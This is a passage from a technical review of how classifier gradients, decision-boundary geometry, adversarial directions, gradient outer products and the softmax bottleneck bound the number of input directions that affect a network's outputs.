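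They then moved across the leaves of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. They started from a test image, chose a random direction, and at each step removed the part of that direction outside the null space of G. The image became steadily noisier until the digit was unrecognisable, while the network still confidently assigned it to the original class. With 784 pixels, a random direction has about 99% of its squared length in the null space, so the procedure amounts to adding random noise with a small correction at every step.

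To move along a leaf, Grementieri and Fioresi projected the direction towards a second test image onto the nine effective directions, took a short step, and repeated the calculation. These paths joined images of different digits and also reached mirrored digits that looked like the letters E and P, which the network had never learned to classify. When they started from a noisy image, however, 10,000 steps led only to a noisy version of the target. They conclude that all valid digits lie on one leaf and that other leaves contain noisier images. On CIFAR-10, the paths were hard to interpret and looked much like simple blends of the two images.

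The conclusion about a single leaf is doubtful, because a path limited to nine directions at each point can reach more than nine dimensions if those directions change along the way. A driver can't move a car directly sideways, but can get it into a parking space by combining steering with driving forwards and backwards. Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, calculated how many dimensions such combinations can reach near a point. Nine directions form 36 pairs, so combining them two at a time can add at most 36 dimensions, for a maximum of 45. At 100 random points, the average was 45 for a network with sigmoid activations and 44.84 for one with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It stayed at nine for a ReLU network, as expected inside a linear region.

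Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* that, in a ReLU network with typical weights, the directions don't change smoothly at the boundaries between regions. To obtain well-defined leaves everywhere, they set the directions to zero on a set of hyperplanes that contains these boundaries, so a leaf can't continue across them. A path between two different digits almost certainly passes through many regions, so finding one doesn't show that both images lie on the same nine-dimensional leaf.

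### Saturation

As a classifier approaches certainty, the softmax derivative shrinks towards zero, which makes G small. This is called saturation. With two classes, G contains the factor p₁p₂, which is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely but about 0.000045 when their logits differ by ten.

Saturation doesn't change the exact rank. Novelli and colleagues show that the gradients of the probabilities span the same space as the gradients of the centred logits, because diag(p) − ppᵀ and the centring matrix Π have the same null space. They then drop Π, which doesn't affect their study of smoothness but could make a count of dimensions too high, since the gradients of ten raw logits can span ten dimensions, one more than those of the centred logits can.

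Graded measures do change. Suppose two pixels determine the logits of a three-class linear classifier, and a step of length one in any direction moves the centred logits by a distance of one. Then JᵀΠJ, which measures the effect on centred logits, has two eigenvalues of one, while the eigenvalues of G depend on the current logits.

| Logits | Eigenvalues of G | Participation ratio of G | Participation ratio of JᵀΠJ |
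|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.371, 0.119 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | 2.00 |

In the last row, the third class is so unlikely that contrasts involving it barely affect the probabilities. A count based on probabilities gives one direction and a count based on centred logits gives two, for the same classifier at the same input.

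Tron and Fioresi found strong saturation in a network trained to 98% accuracy on MNIST. They computed the eigenvalues of G at 10,000 points from each of several datasets. On a logarithmic scale, the largest eigenvalue had a median of −3.10 for MNIST images and 1.17 for random noise, while the ninth had a median of −13.40 for MNIST and −6.66 for noise. If these are natural logarithms, the largest eigenvalue was about 70 times smaller on MNIST than on noise, and the ninth was about 800 times smaller. The differences are far larger if the base is ten. A network with random weights didn't show this pattern, so it comes from training.

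They interpret the small eigenvalues as a sign that the rank drops near the training data, but they prove that only a change in J can lower the exact rank. The eigenvalues of JᵀΠJ would show whether the network has fewer effective directions near training images or is merely more confident about them.

Grementieri and Fioresi avoided the problem by using a partially trained network. They monitored the trace of G, the sum of its eigenvalues, and saw it fall late in training. For their experiments they chose the network after ten passes through the data, when the trace was still about as high as at the start. But the trace is a poor substitute for the rank, since one large eigenvalue can keep it high while the other eight shrink.

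### A search that found 50 directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest change to each image that would alter the predicted class while keeping every pixel value in the valid range. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. This search is greedy because it takes the shortest change available at each step and never revises an earlier choice.

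An exact solution isn't feasible for a deep network, so Paiton and colleagues minimised a combination of the length of the change and the inverse of the classification loss. The lengths they found are therefore upper limits on the true distances. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. The search reached the limit of 50 directions for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how many more there are.

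They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which had also learned from images altered to cause mistakes. The table below shows how many images out of 100 changed predicted class in ResNet-50 within a given length along the first and tenth directions. Paiton and colleagues report these results as accuracies, which convert to numbers of images when divided by each network's overall accuracy.

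| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Pixel values run from zero to one. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 0.0045, roughly one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The changes became visible to a person only after about the 50th direction for the ordinary network, and at around the 20th for the adversarially trained one.

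The lengths kept growing as the search added directions, but more and more slowly. Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random combinations of the directions found for each image, to see whether the boundary was close between them as well. It usually was, though sometimes it was much further away. They reported these distances only where the boundary lay within the valid pixel range, and for the ordinary network that could be as few as 40% of the combinations. The boundary is probably further away in many of the others, so the reported distances may be too short on average.

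On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. This is likely because most pixels are already close to black or white, which leaves little room to change them.

### Why flat boundaries allow only nine

Suppose the logits were linear in the pixels everywhere. A ten-class network would then have nine flat boundaries around any image, one between the predicted class and each other class. The shortest change that alters the prediction would be perpendicular to the nearest boundary. The search requires every later change to be perpendicular to this first one, so later changes would run parallel to that boundary and never cross it. Each step would therefore rule out at least one more boundary, and the search would end after at most nine steps.

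In Paiton and colleagues' results, the number of images whose prediction changed does not drop sharply after the ninth direction. At a length of 0.25, the ordinary network changed its prediction for 90 images along the ninth direction and 89 along the tenth. For the adversarially trained network at a length of 2, the numbers were 82 and 81. The 50 directions can lead to only nine other classes, so for every image at least six directions must lead to the same class.

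The limit of nine assumes that each step finds the shortest change exactly. Longer changes can cross the same boundary in perpendicular directions, just as a person can reach a wall due north by walking north-east or north-west. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove that up to (L/d)² perpendicular changes of length L, rounded down and capped at the number of pixel values, can cross a single flat boundary at distance d. They used this deliberately to find many ways of fooling a network, and found an average of 44 perpendicular directions of length 5 for a fully connected MNIST network. One flat boundary at a distance of 0.75 would allow just as many, so their result is compatible with a single contrast. Paiton and colleagues add that Tramèr and colleagues then forced the altered pixels back into the valid range, which changed the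 angles, and that when they themselves repeated the procedure on 100 images, no two directions were exactly perpendicular.

Inexact steps could also have added some of the directions that Paiton and colleagues found. With a single flat boundary, at least one of 50 perpendicular changes would be at least seven times as long as the shortest possible one. With nine equally close flat boundaries whose normals are perpendicular to each other, that minimum drops to about 2.4 times. But flat boundaries could explain all 50 directions only if the search missed the normals by a wide margin from the start, even though it is designed to find the shortest change each time.

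The more natural explanation is that the boundaries bend. In the earlier two-class example, the boundary is a sphere of radius one in 100 dimensions. At a point halfway from the centre to the surface, G has rank one, and its single direction points outwards to the nearest boundary, 0.5 away. In every perpendicular direction, the boundary is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, away. An exact greedy search would therefore find 100 directions, none longer than about 0.87, even though there is only one contrast. At the centre, the first derivative of the contrast is zero, so G has rank zero, although the boundary is one unit away in every direction.

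The two counts don't conflict, because first derivatives at an image contain no information about how the boundary bends. The bound of nine applies to small changes at one point, but a larger change can reach points where a different set of nine pixel directions affects the logits. Even in a network whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, a search can find more than nine directions if the pieces face different ways. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) notes that the normals to deep networks' boundaries typically span more dimensions than there are classes, which would be impossible if the logits were linear everywhere.

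### Measuring the curvature

A boundary in a 3,072-dimensional space is a 3,071-dimensional surface, so it has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Each measures how sharply the surface bends along one of 3,071 perpendicular directions. A sphere of radius r has a curvature of 1/r in every direction, and a flat surface has zero curvature. Paiton and colleagues count a curvature as positive if the boundary bends round the image, as a sphere does round a point inside it, and as negative if it bends away.

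They measured the curvature for 50 images, at the boundary points along the first ten directions. They trained the networks with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, because ReLU networks have flat boundary pieces joined at sharp corners. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. The curvatures were larger within the subspaces the search had found than within random ones. This fits *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), which found that boundaries near natural images were strongly curved along a few directions and nearly flat along the rest.

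Paiton and colleagues say that earlier formulas for curvature are wrong because they give incorrect values for spheres. The problem is minor for one of these formulas, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues. On a circle of radius one, it gives the correct curvature of one and an extra value of zero for the direction perpendicular to the circle. The errors of these two values average 0.5, which is the error Paiton and colleagues report.

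The sign of the curvature is harder to reconcile with the 50 directions. No part of the boundary can be closer to the image than the nearest boundary point, so a boundary that runs from that point to another in a perpendicular direction must bend round the image on the way. That requires positive curvature somewhere. Yet the ordinary networks tended to have a negative average curvature, even within the subspaces the search had found. The image may be surrounded by many pieces of boundary that each bulge towards it and meet at corners further away. This would also explain why the boundary was sometimes much further away between the directions found. Measurements at the closest points can't confirm this, because the corners are elsewhere.

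Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter, but the search still found 50 directions for every image. In the table above, the tenth direction at a length of 2 changed more predictions than the first did at a length of 1, so the boundary was typically less than twice as far away along the tenth direction as along the first. Flatter boundaries can still allow this because it depends on curvature relative to distance. Scaling up the whole geometry tenfold, for example, makes every boundary ten times as distant and a tenth as curved, but leaves the number of directions and the ratios of their lengths unchanged. The training method affected the distances and curvatures much more than the choice between ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70 did.

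### Strong sensitivity far from a boundary

The strongest direction at an image often points towards a boundary, but its strength doesn't show how close the boundary is. For two classes, dividing the size of the contrast by the length of its gradient gives a first estimate of the distance. A contrast of 0.5 with a gradient of length 1 and a contrast of 10 with a gradient of length 20 both give an estimate of 0.5.

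Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove that the gradient can be equally strong everywhere. They consider two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of the same width. The boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. A classifier that minimises cross-entropy on this problem has the contrast

z₁ − z₂ = αr

where r is the distance from the boundary, with opposite signs on the two sides, and α is the distance between the centres divided by the variance of the clouds. The gradient always points at right angles to the boundary and always has length α. Neither its direction nor its length gives any indication of whether an input is near the boundary or far inside a class.

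The gradient of the probability does depend on the distance from the boundary. Its length is αp₁p₂, which is greatest on the boundary and declines away from it only because the probability saturates. If α is 2, the length falls from 0.5 on the boundary to about 0.005 at a distance of 3, while the length of the contrast's gradient stays at 2.

Even the probabilities aren't a reliable guide with more than two classes. For three equally spaced Gaussian clouds, Panahi and colleagues show that the probabilities can be less sensitive on the boundary between two classes than just to either side of it. This happens near the point where all three classes meet, on the stretch of the boundary where the two leading classes each have a probability between 0.333 and about 0.379. The most sensitive direction there still points straight across the boundary. A small network trained on samples from three such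 clouds behaved the same way.

Hidden features can be even more misleading. In another of their examples, a network has two hidden features, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), and its last layer uses only the first. The hidden features have a sensitivity of 1.01 at the boundary, x₁ = 0. Their sensitivity rises to 2.04 at x₁ = 1, but nearly all of that comes from the feature that the last layer doesn't use.

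## Gradients collected over a whole dataset

At a single image, at most K−1 independent directions affect a classifier's probabilities, but those directions can differ between images. To find the directions that matter over a whole dataset, researchers combine gradients from many images and examine the spectrum of the result. This spectrum can have far more than K−1 large values, even when the classifier is very simple.

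### Stacking and averaging

The line from an image to the nearest point on the decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, provided the boundary is smooth there. Scaling that line to length one gives a boundary normal. A researcher can find one normal for each of n images, stack them as the columns of a matrix N, and calculate its singular values. A two-class linear classifier has a flat boundary, so its normals differ only in sign and N has rank one.

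The gradient outer product is an average instead of a stack. For a single output f, such as the contrast z₁ − z₂ in a two-class network, it is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the dataset. For several outputs it is

M = average of JᵀJ

where J is the Jacobian at each image. For any direction v of length one, vᵀMv is the average squared rate at which the outputs change along v. The leading eigenvector of M is therefore the direction of greatest average sensitivity, and moving a tiny distance along the null space of M changes nothing at any image in the dataset.

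The two methods are similar because NNᵀ/n is the average outer product of the normals, but M uses gradients at the images themselves and gives more weight to longer gradients. With centred logits and n images, the rank of M can reach n(K−1) or the number of pixel values, whichever is smaller.

### Functions that vary only within a subspace

A multi-index function depends on only a few linear combinations of its inputs. It has the form f(x) = g(Ax), where A is a matrix with r rows and r is smaller than the number of inputs. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) lists two equivalent definitions. The first is that f doesn't change when x moves at right angles to some r-dimensional subspace, and the second is that the gradient of f lies in that subspace at every x.

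The gradient outer product M recovers the subspace because of the chain rule, which gives ∇f(x) = Aᵀ∇g(Ax). Every gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of A, so M has rank at most r. Trivedi and Wang (2020), in *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*, prove that the leading r eigenvectors of M span exactly this subspace if the gradients of g vary in all r directions.

Suppose f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² + x₃ is defined on 100 independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance one. Its gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂), 2(x₁ + x₂) and 1 in the first three coordinates and zero in the other 97. Averaging the outer product of the gradient with itself over the inputs gives a matrix whose first three rows start with (8, 8, 0), (8, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and whose other entries are zero. Two of its eigenvalues are 16 and 1, and the other 98 are zero. The gradient at each point is a single direction, but that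 direction changes with x₁ + x₂, so the function as a whole depends on two directions.

Statisticians looked for such subspaces long before deep learning. One method, sliced inverse regression, groups examples with similar outputs and compares the average input of each group. With two classes there are only two averages, so it finds a single direction. *Learning gradients on manifolds* (Mukherjee, Wu and Zhou, 2010) points out this limit and notes that the method can also fail on quadratic functions, whereas gradients can reveal every relevant direction. *Decision Boundary Feature Extraction* (Lee and Landgrebe, 1993) uses vectors normal to the decision boundary to predict the smallest number of features needed to preserve a classifier's accuracy.

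Few real functions are exactly constant in any direction. The active subspace method, which *Active Manifolds* (2019) credits to Constantine and colleagues, therefore looks for a large gap between the eigenvalues of M and keeps only the eigenvectors above it. The subspace they span is the active subspace. The best approximation g to f from a point's position in that subspace is the average of f over all inputs that share the position. Its average squared error satisfies

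average of (f − g)² ≤ C × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

where the λs are the eigenvalues left out and C depends on how the inputs are distributed.

If the omitted eigenvalues are small, the average error is small, but a large eigenvalue can belong to a direction that hardly affects the output. Tansley and colleagues give the example x₂ + cos(n²x₁)/n. With n = 10 and x₁ spread evenly between −π and π, the eigenvalue is 50 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The x₁ term is steep, but its magnitude never exceeds 0.1. A one-dimensional active subspace would still keep x₁ and discard x₂.

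### A sphere needs every direction

Consider again the two-class classifier whose boundary is a sphere, with the contrast

f(x) = ‖x‖² − 1

The gradient is 2x, so M is four times the average of xxᵀ. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the average of xᵢxⱼ is zero for any two different coordinates, and the average of xᵢ² is the same for each. With d inputs and an average squared length of s, this gives

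M = (4s/d) I

All d eigenvalues are equal, so the effective rank is d. With 100 inputs, the effective rank is 100, even though the classifier has one contrast and its local rank is one everywhere except the centre.

Boundary normals give the same answer. The nearest boundary point to x lies in the direction of x, so the normal is x/‖x‖ and the average outer product is I/d. But a researcher with few examples would underestimate the number of directions. With d = 100, the participation ratio of the average outer product NNᵀ/n would be about 50 for 100 examples and about 91 for 1,000.

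*Active Manifolds* gives |x|² as an example of a function with no active subspace. *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (2019) says the same about every function that depends only on distance from a centre, and illustrates this with 1,000 samples.

The classifier does need 100 linear coordinates, because dropping any one direction would make some points inside the sphere indistinguishable from points outside it. But a single nonlinear coordinate, ‖x‖, would be enough. *Surrogate to Poincaré inequalities on manifolds for dimension reduction* (2025) extends the error bound to nonlinear coordinates by measuring how much f varies over the surfaces on which a coordinate is constant. For ‖x‖ these surfaces are spheres, and the error is zero because f is constant on each of them.

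Choosing nonlinear coordinates to fit a function's output is generally ill-posed without further constraints, according to *A Riemannian View on Active Subspaces* (2026), which extends the method to curved input spaces. For example, a classifier's K−1 independent contrasts are themselves nonlinear coordinates that determine the probabilities. If such coordinates are allowed, the count can never exceed K−1 and gives no information about the input space.

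The sphere example also shows how much M depends on the data. Here M is four times the average of xxᵀ, so for the same classifier, M would have rank three if the inputs varied in only three of the 100 directions around the centre.

### Normals in an ImageNet classifier

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues calculated boundary normals for CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, at images from ImageNet's validation set. The singular values of N, the matrix of these normals, fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. They concluded that a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input contains most of the normals.

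Random changes within the span of the first 100 singular vectors altered the predicted class of nearly 38% of test images, which hadn't been used to find this subspace. Random changes of the same length in the whole input space, which has about 150,000 dimensions, altered the predicted class of only 10%. The changes were about 4% as long as a typical image vector.

The normals have something in common across images, but random vectors are a weak comparison. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes has normals proportional to differences between rows of its weight matrix. These span at most 999 dimensions, so their singular values would also fall much faster than those of random vectors in 150,000 dimensions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether CaffeNet's boundaries use more or fewer directions than a linear classifier's would. The 38% also doesn't measure the share of normals inside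 the 100-dimensional subspace, because some images might have needed a larger change.

### From thousands of neurons to dozens

Cui, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to hidden layers in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019). They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the features at several layers. They then counted "active neurons", which are actually directions, since each is a weighted combination of many neurons.

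| Layer | Neurons | Active directions reported |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 105 |
| 5 | 16,384 | 84 |
| 6 | 16,384 | 54 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 36 |

Cui and colleagues define the number of active neurons as the number of directions needed to reach 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues. But their formula takes the square roots of both sums before dividing them, so it stops at 0.95², or about 90%. Their other results agree with this reading. In layer 7, the first 50 directions leave out 6% of the total and the first 75 leave out 3%, so a true 95% threshold would need between 51 and 75 directions instead of 36, which is still a large reduction.

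To test whether the directions were sufficient, Cui and colleagues replaced all the layers after a chosen one with a quadratic polynomial in 50 directions. Before retraining, accuracy fell from the original 93.28% by 0.63 percentage points at layer 7 and by 4.40 points at layer 5, though some of the loss at layer 5 may be due to the polynomial being too simple rather than to missing directions. Retraining recovered most of the loss, but a retrained network is not evidence about the directions in the original one.

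All four counts are well above nine, the number of independent contrasts for ten classes. The counts can exceed nine because the later layers are nonlinear, and they fall as fewer of those layers remain. For the features just before the last linear layer, the count could be at most nine.

The result also depends on the architecture. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with skip connections, the eigenvalues fell more slowly. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because the derivative of each block is the identity matrix plus another term, and such a sum is less likely to have low rank.

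### Several classes without a neural network

Trivedi and Wang extended the gradient outer product from a single output to several classes and estimated it directly from labelled examples. They estimated the class probabilities at each point from the labels of nearby examples, then measured how those estimates changed when they moved each input coordinate in turn slightly up and down. They proved that the resulting matrix, its eigenvalues and its eigenspaces approach the true ones as the number of examples grows.

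To test the matrix, they used it to define distances for a nearest-neighbour classifier, so that differences along sensitive directions counted for more. On MNIST, this reduced the error from 4.93% with ordinary distances to 2.08%, while a method that only reweighted individual pixels reached 4.11%. The error also fell on all seven other datasets they tried. This is good evidence that the matrix identifies useful directions, but the classifier used every eigenvector, each with its own weight, so the experiment doesn't show how many were necessary.

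Mukherjee and colleagues explain that, under earlier guarantees, the error in gradients estimated from examples shrank like n^(−1/p), where n is the number of examples and p the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the error for 784 pixels would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples. They prove a rate of n^(−1/d) for their own estimator, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. If d were 10, halving the error would take 1,024 times as many examples. These rates don't apply to a trained network's gradients, which a computer can calculate exactly.

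### Gradients and first-layer weights

In a fully connected network, the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. The leading eigenvectors of W₁ᵀW₁ are the input directions the layer amplifies most. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that training makes W₁ᵀW₁ proportional to the gradient outer product. They called this the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution) and extended it to later layers by using gradients with respect to each layer's input.

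They tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, with a separate yes-or-no task for each attribute. The correlation between the entries of the two matrices was 0.993 for stubble, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiling and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets and found median correlations above 0.85. In these experiments they started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices, so the correlations describe what training added.

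Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the gradient outer product identifies the inputs that a network uses. Their network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but the largest diagonal entries of its matrix corresponded to pixels around the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.66 points when they replaced everyone's lips with one person's, but by 27.22 points when they replaced the eyes instead.

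High correlations are weak evidence about the number of directions, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the correlation. For example, diagonal matrices with entries (10, 1) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although the first has rank 2 and the second has rank 1.

Tansley and colleagues examined when the match is exact. They consider a network of L linear layers with no nonlinear functions between them, whose Jacobian is the product W_L⋯W₂W₁ at every input. They assume that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps and that the initial weights are balanced, meaning that WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ for each pair of neighbouring layers. Training then preserves the balance. Starting from the last layer and using this equation repeatedly turns JᵀJ into a power of the first layer's matrix:

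M = (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ, so W₁ᵀW₁ = M^(1/L)

Radhakrishnan and colleagues had proved the two-layer case, with an exponent of 1/2, in a later version of their work. Tansley and colleagues prove that if the initial weights are not balanced, weight decay shrinks the gap exponentially over time. In an experiment with five linear layers followed by a ReLU layer, they calculated M for the linear part, and the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and M^(1/5) rose from 0.915 to 1.000.

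The exponent makes a large difference to any graded count of directions, such as the participation ratio, but doesn't change the exact rank. If M has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, its participation ratio is 1.02. In a balanced five-layer linear network, the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ would then be about 2.51 and 1, with a participation ratio of 1.69.

For nonlinear networks the match can fail completely. Let f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), with inputs spread evenly over a square centred on zero. A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute f exactly with W₁ᵀW₁ equal to the identity matrix. But M has eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so no power of M is proportional to the identity. Tansley and colleagues then add a third unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero, which makes the match perfect without changing the output. First-layer weights can therefore give a misleading count even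 when a network computes its target exactly.

There is still some encouraging evidence for ordinary networks. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two to five layers on a function of 20 inputs that depends on only five directions. The singular values of W₁ reflected this low-dimensional structure at every depth, more accurately with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

### Which output to differentiate

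A gradient outer product depends on which output the researcher differentiates. Suppose that in a two-class network, the gradient of the contrast z₁ − z₂ has the same length at two images, one on the decision boundary and one classified confidently, with a contrast of 10. The table gives the weight of the boundary image relative to the confident one, assuming that the shared shift is constant and that the network classifies the confident image correctly.

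| Quantity | Relative weight of the boundary image | Affected by a varying shared shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | 1 | Yes |
| Centred logits | 1 | No |
| Local data matrix G | about 5,500 | No |
| Probabilities | about 30 million | No |
| Cross-entropy loss | about 120 million | No |

When the gradients are of probabilities or the loss, a few uncertain images can determine the whole spectrum. A good classifier has few images near its boundary, so the estimate may depend on a small and unusual sample. This applies to the VGG-19 counts, which came from gradients of the loss.

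Centred logits avoid the problem by weighting both images equally, but they also count changes in confidence that cannot alter a decision. Boundary normals count only directions that change the decision, but parts of the boundary may lie far from any real data. *Feature extraction and classification algorithms for high-dimensional data* therefore distinguishes the "effective decision boundary", the part that actually separates the classes. For example, if all the inputs to the sphere classifier were close to the sphere's north pole, the effective boundary would be a nearly flat cap, and one direction would be almost enough to determine the output.

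A more basic fault of raw logits is that their gradients include the shared shift. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that an input-dependent shift can change these gradients arbitrarily. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses such a shift to alter a heat map meant to locate a football in a photograph.

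The effect on M is easy to calculate. If m is the mean logit, then

JᵀJ = JᵀΠJ + K∇m∇mᵀ

The first term comes from the centred logits and the second from the shift shared by all the logits. Adding ½‖x‖² to every logit of a linear ten-class classifier with 784 input pixels leaves every probability unchanged but could raise the rank of M from nine to 784.

The shared part can be hard to spot because it may look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret each logit as the logarithm of how likely the image is given the class, up to a constant. On this reading, a shared shift changes the network's implicit model of what images look like without changing how it tells classes apart. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100 to improve this implicit model, its logit gradients became clearer, but its accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Clear patterns in raw-logit gradients are therefore poor evidence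 of how a network tells classes apart.

The remedy is to use JᵀΠJ, which measures changes in the centred logits. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (2018) gives a more general framework. It replaces JᵀJ with JᵀRJ, where the matrix R defines how to measure the size of a change in the outputs, and derives an error bound for the chosen R. JᵀΠJ is the case R = Π. The local data matrix is not covered by this framework because its weighting changes with the input.

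### Normalising, centring and scaling

Scaling every gradient to length one removes the effect of saturation, but it also discards real differences in strength. Suppose the gradient is (10, 0) at half the images and (0, 1) at the other half. M then has eigenvalues of 50 and 0.5 and a participation ratio of 1.02. After normalisation, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the participation ratio is 2. The ratio reflects how strongly the output responds along each direction before normalisation, and how often each direction is the relevant one afterwards.

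In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) normalise the gradients, so the eigenvalues add up to one. The sum of the first k eigenvalues is then the average share of a gradient's squared length that lies in the leading k directions.

They call their matrix a covariance matrix, which could lead to a serious mistake because a covariance calculation normally subtracts the mean over the dataset. A linear two-class classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so subtracting the mean gradient would leave a matrix of zeros and a count of zero directions. The mean to subtract is the one over the classes, as with a table of logits.

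The spectrum of M depends on the units of the inputs, just as the spectrum of W depends on the units of the features. The 2018 framework offers a way around this for normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix Σ, because its error bound depends on Σ as well as M, and the eigenvalues of ΣM don't change when the inputs are rescaled. A direction with an eigenvalue of 100 in M but an input variance of 0.0001 contributes only 0.01. For a linear classifier with R = Π, the non-zero eigenvalues of ΣM are the same as those of the covariance matrix of the centred logits. Using ΣM doesn't reduce the count for the sphere, though, because evenly spread inputs make Σ, like M, proportional to the identity.

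### Directions that decide rare cases

Whatever output or units are chosen, averaging over a dataset can hide a direction that strongly affects only a few images. Suppose the output changes at a rate of 1 along one direction for every image, and at a rate of 10 along a second, perpendicular direction for one image in 10,000. The second direction's average squared rate is 100/10,000, or 0.01. This is about 1% of the total, so a 95% threshold would discard the second direction, even though it has ten times the effect of the first on the images it influences. Normalising the gradients reduces its share further, to about 0.01%.

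The error bound for active subspaces limits only the average squared error, so the error on rare inputs can still be large. A researcher can instead record the largest rate of change along each direction, or calculate a separate gradient outer product for each class or for a group of unusual images. Either approach works only if the dataset contains the rare cases.

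## The next-token scores of a language model

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens. Given some text (the context), it assigns a logit to every token in a vocabulary of around 100,000. The last layer computes all the logits from d hidden features. Since d is usually only a few thousand, it limits the number of independent contrasts between tokens. In ResNet-50, the number of classes is the limit, because the last layer has about twice as many features as classes.

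For example, *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes a model trained with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and 4,096 features. The vocabulary would allow 49,151 independent contrasts between logits, but ΠW has rank at most 4,096, so at least 45,055 independent contrasts are zero in every context.

### The softmax bottleneck

Without a bias, the logits z = Wh are a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so they lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

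log p = z − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) **1**

The last term subtracts the same number from every logit, and that number varies from context to context. The log-probabilities therefore lie in the space spanned by the columns of W and **1**, which has at most d+1 dimensions. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, prove this and note that the space has only d dimensions if **1** is already a linear combination of the columns of W. The extra dimension comes from the shared logit shift. Centring removes it, because Π log p = ΠWh, and the bound returns to d. A bias can raise each bound by one, but it adds the same vector in every context, so the differences between contexts still span at most d dimensions after centring.

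*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit. If a table of the true log-probabilities of every token in every context has rank greater than d+1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are. The paper also hypothesized that natural language has such a high rank.

Suppose a model has three tokens and one feature (d = 1), and the entries of W are 1, 0 and −1. A feature value of t gives the logits (t, 0, −t), which are already centred and always lie on one line. The log-probabilities are about (−0.41, −1.41, −2.41) at t = 1 and all −1.10 at t = 0. These two vectors point in different directions, so the log-probabilities span two dimensions, or d + 1. Because the logits satisfy z₁ + z₃ = 2z₂, the probabilities must satisfy p₁p₃ = p₂². The model therefore can't give tokens 1 and 3 a probability of 0.45 each and token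 2 a probability of 0.1, since 0.45² is about 0.2 and 0.1² is 0.01.

Kanai and colleagues attribute the bottleneck to the logarithm undoing the exponential, which leaves a linear function of the features. Multiplying each exponential by the sigmoid of the same logit removes the bound, as does averaging the probabilities from several softmax functions. Most language models still use ordinary softmax.

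### Tokens that can never be ranked first

In the example, token 2 always has a logit of zero, halfway between the other two, so it can never have the largest logit. The same happens in higher dimensions whenever a token's row of W lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The token's logit is then a weighted average of other logits and can't exceed all of them. A program that always picks the most likely token will therefore never choose it, though one that samples tokens according to their probabilities could.

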